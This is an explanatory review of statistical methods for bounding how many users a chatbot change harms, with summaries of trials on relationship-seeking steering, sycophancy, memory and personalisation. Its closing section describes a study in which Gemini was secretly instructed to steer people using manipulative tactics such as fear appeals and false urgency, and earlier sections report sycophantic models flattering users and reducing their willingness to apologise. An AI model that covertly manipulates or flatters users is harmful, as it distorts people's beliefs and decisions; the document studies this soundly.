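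A weaker assumption is that B harms no more than some chosen share of users. Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, credit this idea to the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl and extend it to several treatments and outcome levels. They use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the lowest and highest values that fit both the data and the assumptions. In the isolated-users example, a cap of 5% gives a range of 2% to 5%, but the upper limit is just the assumed cap. A cap of 1% contradicts the data, so the program would find no solution. One of their sample assumptions, that 99.5% of students would score at least as well with more than ten hours of study a week as with five to ten, seems hard to verify.

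Researchers could also assume that people who would do well under one version are more likely than others to do well under the other. The fraction harmed in each group then can't exceed m0 × (1 − m1), which lowers the upper bound in the example from 9% to about 6.6%. The assumption is plausible for many medical treatments, because healthier patients tend to do better whichever treatment they get. It is less safe for chatbots, because the people who do well with a brusque chatbot may be the ones who do badly with a warm one by becoming attached to it.

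### Combining several trials

Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, show how several trials of the same two treatments could identify the fraction harmed. Let p be the chance of doing well under B for people who would do well under A, and q the same chance for people who would do badly under A. The key assumption is that p and q are the same in every trial, although the trials may recruit people who do better or worse under A. Each trial then supplies one equation:

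m1 = m0 × p + (1 − m0) × q.

Two trials with different values of m0 are enough to find p and q. Suppose that 90% of users do well under A and 91% under B in one trial, and that the figures in a more vulnerable population are 80% and 87%. Then p = 95% and q = 55%. The fraction harmed is m0 × (1 − p), which is 4.5% in the first trial and 4% in the second. A third trial allows a partial test, because the same p and q have to fit all three results. Wu and Mao point out that passing the test means only that the data provide no evidence against the assumption.

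Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, apply the same equations to subgroups of a single trial. Isolated and other users could then stand in for two trials:

0.60 = 0.70 × p + 0.30 × q,

0.9875 = 0.95 × p + 0.05 × q.

The solution is p = 1.065 and q = −0.485. Neither can be a probability, so the assumption is false here. The assumption requires the gap between the two groups to be no wider under B than under A, but B widened it from 25 points to almost 39. Isolation must therefore change how people respond to B, even among those who would have had the same outcome under A.

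Shahn and Madigan ran into the same difficulty with real data from a large experiment that mailed people appeals to vote. The mailings raised turnout on average but could still have deterred some people. When the researchers grouped people by sex, age or past voting, their estimate of the chance that a person who would have voted anyway still voted after a mailing was above 100%. After they adjusted for other characteristics, the estimate was exactly 100%, which would mean that the mailings deterred nobody. Because this estimate was at the edge of the possible range, their usual confidence intervals were also invalid.

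Shahn and Madigan argue that the assumption can hold exactly only in unusual circumstances. An isolated user who would do well under A probably has some other advantage, such as a steady job, that a sociable user doesn't need. That advantage is likely to matter under B too, so the two users' chances under B will differ. They expect most violations to be small and recommend checking how much the answer changes if p and q differ a little between groups. The estimates can also be imprecise. In a simulation with 10,000 people, their estimate of p had a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which in the isolated-users example would be almost as large as the whole range from 2% to 9%.

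### Two definitions of harm

Whether the fraction of users harmed should affect a release depends partly on what counts as harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines it by comparing people's outcomes with those they would have had under a default action. Its main example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but treatment 1 harms nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and that a rule based only on recovery rates can't explain why.

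They propose subtracting a penalty for expected harm from the expected outcome. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and lost only 2% of the benefit. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, any objective based only on actual outcomes will lead to needless harm after some change in circumstances, even if the system retrains in the new circumstances.

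All this assumes that the decision-maker knows how each person would respond to each treatment, which a trial does not reveal. In the paper's example, trials comparing each treatment with no treatment would produce identical data, showing only that the fraction harmed by each treatment is between 0 and 20%. Doctors who prefer treatment 1 must know something more, for instance that treatment 2 is toxic. A company might likewise have evidence about how a chatbot harms people, but that evidence would have to come from outside the comparison of trial arms.

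The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reject the individual comparison as a basis for decisions, calling it "dangerously misguided" (quoted in Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023, *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*). Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish counterfactual harm, which is the individual comparison, from interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in the interventionist sense if it gives people with the patient's known characteristics a worse expected outcome than the alternative. A trial identifies this directly. By this definition, B harms isolated users as a group and does not harm the others, although up to 1.25% of the others may be worse off with B.

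Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but most of their criticism is of the counterfactual one. A rule that gives extra weight to deaths caused by a treatment will generally lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a drug saves ten patients who would have died and kills eight who would have lived. A rule that counts each death caused by the drug twice would reject it, because it would weigh 16 deaths against 10 lives saved, and two more patients would die. No one could check afterwards whether the rule had achieved its aim, because no one ever learns which patients the drug would save and which it would kill.

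For a two-valued outcome, the approaches disagree only when harms and benefits have unequal weights. The share helped minus the share harmed is always m1 − m0, so with equal weights it doesn't matter who the harmed users are. Now suppose the company counts each harmed user w times as heavily as each helped user. In the isolated-users example, the share helped is one point larger than the share harmed, so the net benefit in percentage points is

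share helped − w × share harmed = 1 − (w − 1) × share harmed.

With the share harmed between 2% and 9%, the company should release B if w is below about 1.11 and keep A if w is above 1.5. Between those values, the trial can't show which choice is better, and the company needs a further rule for deciding under ignorance. At w = 1.15, releasing B could be anywhere from 0.70 points better to 0.35 points worse than keeping A. A rule that avoids the worst possible result would keep A. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret would release B, because the company could lose at most 0.35 points by releasing B but up to 0.70 by keeping A. Deciding by expected outcomes doesn't require a choice between such rules, and Sarvet and Stensrud object that this approach makes decisions depend on that subjective choice even with unlimited data.

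### What each side can answer

Mueller and Pearl argue that analysts who look only at averages will miss harms. Their example, described in Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, 79% of men die without the drug and 51% die with it, which is consistent with the drug killing nobody. Mueller and Pearl then add records of men who chose for themselves whether to take it, and calculate that the drug would kill 21% of all men.

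Sarvet and Stensrud reply that an analyst who uses the same records can find the same harm from averages. The trial shows how many men die when everyone takes the drug, and the records show how many die among those who choose it. From the difference, the analyst can work out the death rate the remaining men would have if they took it. The drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among these men, who make up 30% of the total, and 30% of 70 is the 21% that Mueller and Pearl found. The rejoinder also proves a general result for this setting. When both approaches use the same trial data and records, the lower bound on the fraction harmed is above zero exactly when some recognisable group does worse on average. The isolated-users example fits this result because all of the 2% comes from the average loss among isolated users. A company could gather similar evidence by letting a third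 group of users choose between A and B, if they came from the same population as the users in the trial.

This is a good answer on detecting harm, but it doesn't settle how much weight a detected harm should have. It also doesn't address harm within a group that gains on average, which a trial can neither establish nor exclude. Kallus writes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'", and the company can at least use the upper bound to see how much harm it can't rule out.

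The case for giving harms extra weight rests on a difference between making people worse off and failing to make them better off. Sarvet and Stensrud note that this treats one option as doing something and the other as doing nothing. That makes some sense when comparing a drug with no drug, but less for a company that built both versions and chooses every day which one to run. If B had come first, replacing it with A would have harmed between 3% and 10% of users, more than replacing A with B does. A defender of the individual comparison could answer that the order matters to users, because they have built habits around A and most never asked for a change. This supports giving some extra weight to harms to existing users, but it hardly supports doing so for people who sign up after the release.

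### Three releases in a row

Sawant and Stensrud found a different problem with comparing individuals, which appears only when there are more than two options. Their example is about three treatments for tuberculosis, but it works equally well for three successive versions of a chatbot. Suppose users end up at one of six levels of wellbeing, from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), in these proportions:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
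|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Version 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The company releases a new version if it helps at least as many users as it harms. Compared with version 1, version 2 harms only people who drop from level 4 to level 2. Half of all users are at level 2 under version 2, and at most a sixth of all users can have risen there from level 1, so between a third and a half are worse off. Everyone else is better off, so the company releases version 2. Comparing version 3 with version 2 gives the same range, so the company releases version 3 as well.

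But version 3 is worse than version 1 for most people. Five sixths of users are at level 4 under version 1, and five sixths are at level 3 under version 3. At least two thirds of all users must be in both groups, so between two thirds and five sixths are worse off under version 3. The company followed its rule at every step, yet under the same rule it would have chosen version 1 over version 3.

This happens because the rule counts how many users do better or worse and ignores by how much. Going from version 1 to version 2 lifts some users off the lowest level, while going from version 2 to version 3 lifts some from level 5 to level 6, and the rule treats these gains as equal. It can't happen when the outcome has only two values, because the rule then amounts to comparing averages.

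Expected outcomes always give a consistent ranking, but only after someone has decided how much each level is worth. If the levels count as 1 to 6, all three versions average 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud give two other sets of values, both of which keep the levels in the same order:

| Value of levels 1 to 6 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
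| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The second set reverses the ranking from the first, and other sets of values can produce any other order. A company that averages wellbeing questionnaire scores has already chosen a set of values, perhaps without noticing, by treating every one-point step as equally important.

Supporters of the individual comparison can reasonably reply that Richens and colleagues' measure weighs each harm by its size, rather than just counting the people harmed, and compares every option with one default. If version 1 remains the default, each later version gets a single score, so the ranking can't go round in a circle. With the levels numbered 1 to 6, the average harm to users is between 0.67 and 1 point for version 2 and between 0.67 and 0.83 for version 3. Version 3 harms more people than version 2, but each of them by less. The circle appears when the baseline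 changes with every release, as it does when a company tests each new version only against the current one. Keeping a small group of users on version 1 would show how far the product has drifted from that version.

### Giving different users different versions

In the isolated-users example, the company can avoid most of the dispute by keeping isolated users on A and moving the others to B. The share of users doing well then rises to 93%, compared with 91% if everyone gets B. At most 1% of all users are worse off than they would have been under A, compared with between 2% and 9% under a full release. The split release is better than a full release under both definitions of harm. Even in the worst case, a company would prefer to leave everyone on A only if it counted a harmed user more than four times as heavily as a helped one.

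The plan depends on knowing who is isolated when assigning versions. Some isolated users will not say so when asked, and they would get B, which is worse for them on average.

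## Trials lasting weeks: wellbeing, attachment and dependence

The company's trial of versions A and B is invented, but Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have run one much like it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports their four-week trial, which compared warmer and colder versions of one chatbot and measured wellbeing and attachment.

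### Five versions of one model

The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. At each layer of its calculations, such a model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for another list of the same length, the steering vector, that would change the model's manner when they added it at one particular layer. They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking: it might joke, express feelings or describe personal experiences. The other kept its distance. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During a conversation, the calculation at that layer is

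new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector.

The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gave five model versions with the same weights. The model is unchanged at 0, warmest at 1 and most formal at −1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the versions seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose but stayed about equally coherent.

The trial used steering rather than simpler system-prompt instructions such as "be warm" or "be formal" because users can easily override such instructions. When simulated users asked midway through a conversation for a closer friend or a plainer tool, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered versions shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model also shifted easily, so the main analysis compares the two relationship-seeking versions (λ above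 0) with the two relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

The vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user regardless of merit. In the team's tests, it rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. If people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, the trial can't show whether warmth or sycophancy was the cause.

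The 2,028 participants matched the UK adult population in age, gender and race. The researchers randomised λ, the topic (emotional or political) and the chatbot's memory, giving 20 combinations, with about 400 people at each value of λ. They asked everyone to talk to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

This fixed schedule removes one way in which a warm chatbot could make people dependent, which is by keeping them talking for longer.

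Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session, 1,820 (91%) reached the end, which is good for a month of daily sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ between arms. At the end, participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, and the relationship-seeking arms scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 than the others. Because about 9% of the answers are missing, the true difference could be anywhere from −3.5 to 14. However, it would be −3.5 only if everyone who left the relationship-seeking arms would have answered 0 and everyone who left the others would have answered 100, which is hardly believable.

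### More attachment, no more wellbeing

These are the average differences between the relationship-seeking and the relationship-avoiding versions:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
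| Reliance on it | +2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues call sadness at the end of the week "separation distress" and treat it as their main measure of attachment. They assess it with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The emotional health score combines questionnaires on wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and the social health score combines measures of loneliness and social contact.

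The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded. They were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because people had warmed to the formal versions. Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of the conversations rose in every arm, but faster with relationship-seeking versions. The researchers describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. The evidence for increased wanting is weaker, since most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

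The team also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so they earned nothing extra for the time a goodbye took. Overall, 44% said goodbye, with no significant difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding arms. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions, but also fairly common at the coldest setting. This evidence for an effect on attachment is weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

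Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. A company that tested only the warmest version against the unsteered one could therefore underestimate the effects of a milder one. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as λ = 0.28, which is not far from the peak.

The peak belongs to the average, however, and need not belong to any user. Here are invented attachment scores for two equally large groups:

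| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of users | 40 | 58 | 60 |
| Second half of users | 60 | 58 | 40 |
| Mean | 50 | 58 | 50 |

Average attachment is highest at λ = 0.5, although the first half would be most attached to the warmest version and the second half to the unsteered one. Each participant in the trial got only one value of λ, so the trial shows the bottom row but not the rows above it.

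The finding of no significant effect on emotional health is more informative than most such findings because the estimate is precise. The 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. A minority of users could still have been seriously harmed. If the relationship-seeking versions lowered emotional health by half a standard deviation in one person in 20 and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations, well inside the interval.

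### What the conversations are compared with

People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political debates. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the emotional group would do worse than a random person from the political group about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

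This comparison was randomised, but on its own it can't show whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered further questions about a month later. People who had talked about politics for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had talked about their feelings had about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take time from something more beneficial, rather than doing direct harm.

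The evidence for that interpretation is weaker because nobody randomly assigned people to the month of sessions or the single session. Both groups came from the same pool of paid volunteers, but people who sign up for daily sessions may have steadier lives than those who sign up for one. The same caution applies to the finding that the odds of people saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session (odds ratio 2.02). The researchers label these comparisons non-causal.

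Within the single-session trial, where λ was assigned at random, the relationship-seeking versions had no significant effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. The estimated effect was 1.3 points, compared with 5.8 after a month of use. This fits the idea that attachment takes repeated contact but doesn't prove it.

### The 23% with signs of dependency

Kirk and colleagues also classified individual participants. They estimated whether each person's liking for the AI rose or fell over the month, and whether that person's sadness at the end of each week rose or fell. The combinations give four profiles:

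| Liking | Sadness at parting | Researchers' interpretation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| rising | rising | aligned engagement | 45.2% |
| falling | falling | aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| rising | falling | healthy satiation | 13.8% |
| falling | rising | signs of dependency | 23.0% |

The classification compares a person's fourth week with their first under one version, not with how the same person would have fared under another version. The last row therefore does not show the share of people whom the AI made dependent. Someone in that row might have shown the same pattern with a formal chatbot, or with no chatbot during a gloomy month.

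The labels are also less reliable than a diagnosis would be. Each person's trend in sadness is based on at most four weekly answers, and the statistical model pulls uncertain individual trends towards the average. Average sadness was rising, so people whose answers showed no clear trend were more likely to be placed in a row marked "rising". A person also counts as showing signs of dependency however slight the two trends are, although the team checked how results changed with the size of the trends.

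The trial can estimate the causal effect of the model version on how often this profile occurred. The profile was more common with relationship-seeking versions (odds ratio 1.28). The researchers express this difference as a "number needed to harm" of 23, which is 1 divided by the difference in rates. Together, these figures imply that about 25% of people had the profile with relationship-seeking versions and about 21% with relationship-avoiding ones.

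"One additional person in 23" is a net figure. If the profile counts as the bad outcome, 79% of people do well under the relationship-avoiding versions and 75% under the others. The bounds from the previous section then give

4% ≤ fraction harmed ≤ 25%.

The relationship-seeking versions could have caused the profile in as few as one person in 23 while preventing it in nobody, or in as many as one in four while preventing it in one in five. For a participant who had the profile with a relationship-seeking version, the probability that they would not have had it with a relationship-avoiding version (the probability of necessity) is between about 17% and 100%.

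Even these ranges don't account for sampling error. The test was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025, so an ordinary 95% interval for the difference in rates would run from about 0 to 9 percentage points. The lower limits of both ranges could therefore be close to zero. The contrast was stronger, with a number needed to harm of 11, between people who had emotional conversations with relationship-seeking versions and people who had political ones with relationship-avoiding versions. However, those groups differed in both conversation topic and type of version.

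The trial indicates that a month of short conversations with relationship-seeking versions makes UK adults sadder, on average, about parting with the chatbot than a month with relationship-avoiding ones. It does not establish that any particular participant in the last row of the table would have been in a different row after using a relationship-avoiding version.

### Nine assigned conditions and an unassigned number of minutes

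In another four-week trial, participants largely chose how much time they spent with the chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions, each combining a way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the team registered the trial in advance and measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

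The paper's main message changed between versions. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues wrote that participants were less lonely on average after the month, especially with the engaging voice, but that long daily use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". The October 2025 revision reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

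Only the comparison of assigned conditions is randomised, and its null result is less precise than Kirk and colleagues' result for emotional health. With about 327 people using each mode, an unadjusted comparison of two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores increases that chance, but the trial could still have missed a small effect of voice or topic.

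The March version reported that loneliness fell over the four weeks, but every arm had a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell how much of the fall, if any, was due to ChatGPT. Some people probably signed up in an unusually lonely month and would have felt better four weeks later anyway. Taking part in a study might also have cheered people up a little.

The link between heavy use and bad outcomes may not be causal, because the trial did not assign how long people used the chatbot. Lonely people may have used it more because they were lonely. Critics raised this objection soon after the March release, and pointed out that average use was only about five minutes a day, which seems little time to make someone lonelier. Cathy Mengying Fang, the lead author, had already warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm, since the trial had not controlled time spent as a main factor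 and had no group without a chatbot (MIT Media Lab, *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*).

The researchers did adjust for how lonely people were at the start. The critics wanted them to analyse the change in loneliness instead of the final score, but this would make less difference than it seems. Suppose the analysis fits

final loneliness = a + b × starting loneliness + c × daily minutes.

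Subtracting starting loneliness from both sides gives

change in loneliness = a + (b − 1) × starting loneliness + c × daily minutes.

The coefficient on minutes, c, is the same in both equations. Leaving starting loneliness out of the second equation would change c, but it would not make c causal.

The critics' broader point still holds, because a starting score can't capture what happens later. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, they may become lonelier and also spend more evenings with ChatGPT. The data would then show heavy use alongside growing loneliness, even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little. The opposite error is also possible, because people whose lives are going well may use the chatbot more out of curiosity, which would hide some harm.

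OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), reports that voice was associated with better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration". The same adjustment made a harmful version look helpful in the invented example of lonely users.

Researchers could test the effect of time spent with the model by assigning it, for instance by capping use at five minutes a day in one arm and thirty in another. The critics recommended an experiment of this kind. It would also help the company learn how much dependence a warm version causes by keeping people talking, which Kirk and colleagues' trial can't show because everyone in it had the same schedule.

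The company can currently say that the nine conditions did not produce detectably different average outcomes after four weeks among people like these volunteers. It can't tell whether a man who used ChatGPT for twenty minutes a day and ended the month lonelier would have been less lonely if he had used it for five minutes a day.

### Five days with a chatbot that knows its user

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to attachment or wellbeing, although participants noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose AI had memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. Warmth also made people feel known. Even without memory, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones.

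*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Google DeepMind, focused on personalisation. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day, for five days in a row, asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships with other people. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey version received a profile that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality.

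Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and dropout did not differ significantly between arms. The analysis excludes seven people who failed both attention checks, leaving 992. Its results therefore describe only people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

Personalisation had no significant effect on how close people felt to the chatbot. Average closeness was 4.16 in the control arm, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Personalisation also had no significant effect on regret about sharing information or on how many of the AI's impossible suggestions people accepted in a final test. The researchers had planned for 380 people per arm, which would have given them at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but they ended up with about 330. Much smaller effects could have gone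 undetected.

Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three arms, and people's opinion of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose too. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the trial did not randomise exposure, since everyone was assigned five sessions. The topics also changed from day to day, and people may answer the same questionnaire differently by the fifth time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, engagement fell with the relationship-seeking versions and rose with the others. That difference can be attributed to the versions because they were randomly assigned, but comparing randomised arms can't show what caused a trend they all share.

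The rate at which people revealed personal information in their messages grew faster over the five days in the memory arm. People in that arm did not report disclosing more, so a company that relied on questionnaires would have missed this difference. However, the analysis of disclosure counts was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of outcomes they tested.

After the first session, people in both personalised arms were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control arm. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. That could be true of the survey version, but the memory version had no earlier session to draw on that day. Its system prompt did include instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these may explain the difference. Because the trial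 compared whole model versions, an effect attributed to memory may come from the prompt's wording instead.

After five days, people in the control and memory arms were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Unexpectedly, people in the survey arm did not show the same drop, and their difference from the control arm was significant for asking experts, even after correcting for multiple tests. The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from a file of personal data feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, but the trial did not test that explanation.

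The most useful finding for the company is that, on average, adding memory to a chatbot didn't detectably change how close people felt to it over five days of advice. One participant may have grown attached because the chatbot remembered her mother's illness, while another may have felt watched and withdrawn. Their reactions would cancel out in the average, and neither used the version without memory, so the trial can't show how either would have felt without it.

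## Short experiments on judgement, manipulation and protective measures

A single conversation can change someone's judgement, and researchers can recruit thousands of people for experiments that short. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o, with which they discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds. To qualify, they had to recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.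 Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and participants read an AI reply that either agreed with that verdict or approved of what the poster had done.

These are the average differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions, in points on scales from 1 to 7:

| Outcome | Real conflict | Imagined, first experiment | Imagined, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.04 | +2.04 | +1.53 |
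| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −0.49 | −1.45 | −1.03 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | +0.42 | higher |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.61 | +0.54 | higher |

The "dependence" in the paper's title refers mainly to the last row, in which people say they would come back. That is quite different from the dependence the company wants to measure in its trial of versions A and B.

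### Approval and condemnation

The 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* includes the instructions for both versions in the live experiment. The non-sycophantic version had to respond as someone who views the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Its instructions included "You believe that the user was in the wrong" and described the user's choices as ones that "did not make sense". The sycophantic version had the opposite instructions, to treat the same actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Both had to stay polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

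Cheng and colleagues' experiment compares a chatbot that approves of whatever the user did with one that condemns it. People rated how right they felt at about 4.2 points with the condemning version and 5.2 with the approving one. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of this difference came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from condemnation lowering it. The researchers left out a neutral arm because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A neutral version might therefore have produced a score closer to the approving version's, but the experiment can't confirm this.

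The sycophantic version resembles real products. Commercial models given the same conversations up to a given point approved of the user's actions about as often as the sycophantic version did. In a separate test on general advice questions, 11 models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the replies that took a clear position, compared with 39% for human replies. The condemning version is unusual, and Tappin objects in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that it is probably not what most people would otherwise turn to.

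It is also unclear whether the live experiment measured harm. The researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which either side could have a reasonable case, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because the forum had reached a verdict on them, although the participants had no relationship to lose.

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages after non-sycophantic replies and in 50% after sycophantic ones. The bounds given earlier for two-valued outcomes imply that between 25% and 50% of people would have apologised only after the non-sycophantic reply. Ignoring sampling error, there is therefore at least a 50% chance that someone who didn't apologise after a sycophantic reply would have done so after the non-sycophantic one. This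 lower bound is unusually informative, but the non-sycophantic reply told people they were in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone" can be susceptible, partly because the effects hardly varied with age, personality or other traits. The data don't quite support this, because one half of the sample in the live experiment could have responded considerably more strongly than the other without the researchers noticing. The effect on how much participants felt they were in the right had a standard error of about 0.11 points. By the earlier arithmetic for subgroups, the effects in two equal halves of the sample would have to differ by about 0.64 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

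In the second imagined-conflict experiment, sycophancy seemed to have larger effects on people who considered the adviser objective. But people rated the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, which may have influenced the rating. Comparing people by this rating therefore has the same flaw as comparing heavy users in two arms.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Unlike the sycophantic version, which agreed with people, a manipulative chatbot is meant to steer them towards its operator's goal. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

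Participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, they rated their support for a public policy, divided a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or stated a preference between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three arms. In two arms, they talked for at least five turns with Gemini, which secretly argued for one option. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The other was told only to argue for the option without deceiving people or inventing facts. In the third arm, people read cards that also favoured one option.

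Afterwards, participants marked their position again and made two more choices. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake bonus money on their chosen investments. In the health experiments, they could ask for a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

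The paper's counts give these shares:

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
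| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

A belief counted as flipped if the person started on the side of 50 opposed to the goal and ended on the other side. People who started at 50 or on the favoured side could only be counted as strengthening their belief, which required moving at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

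Both versions of Gemini changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did. They also led more people to sign petitions and stake money, but did not significantly affect donations or requests for a financial adviser. In health, only the manipulative version flipped significantly more beliefs than the cards. The version given only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards, and neither version significantly affected what people did.

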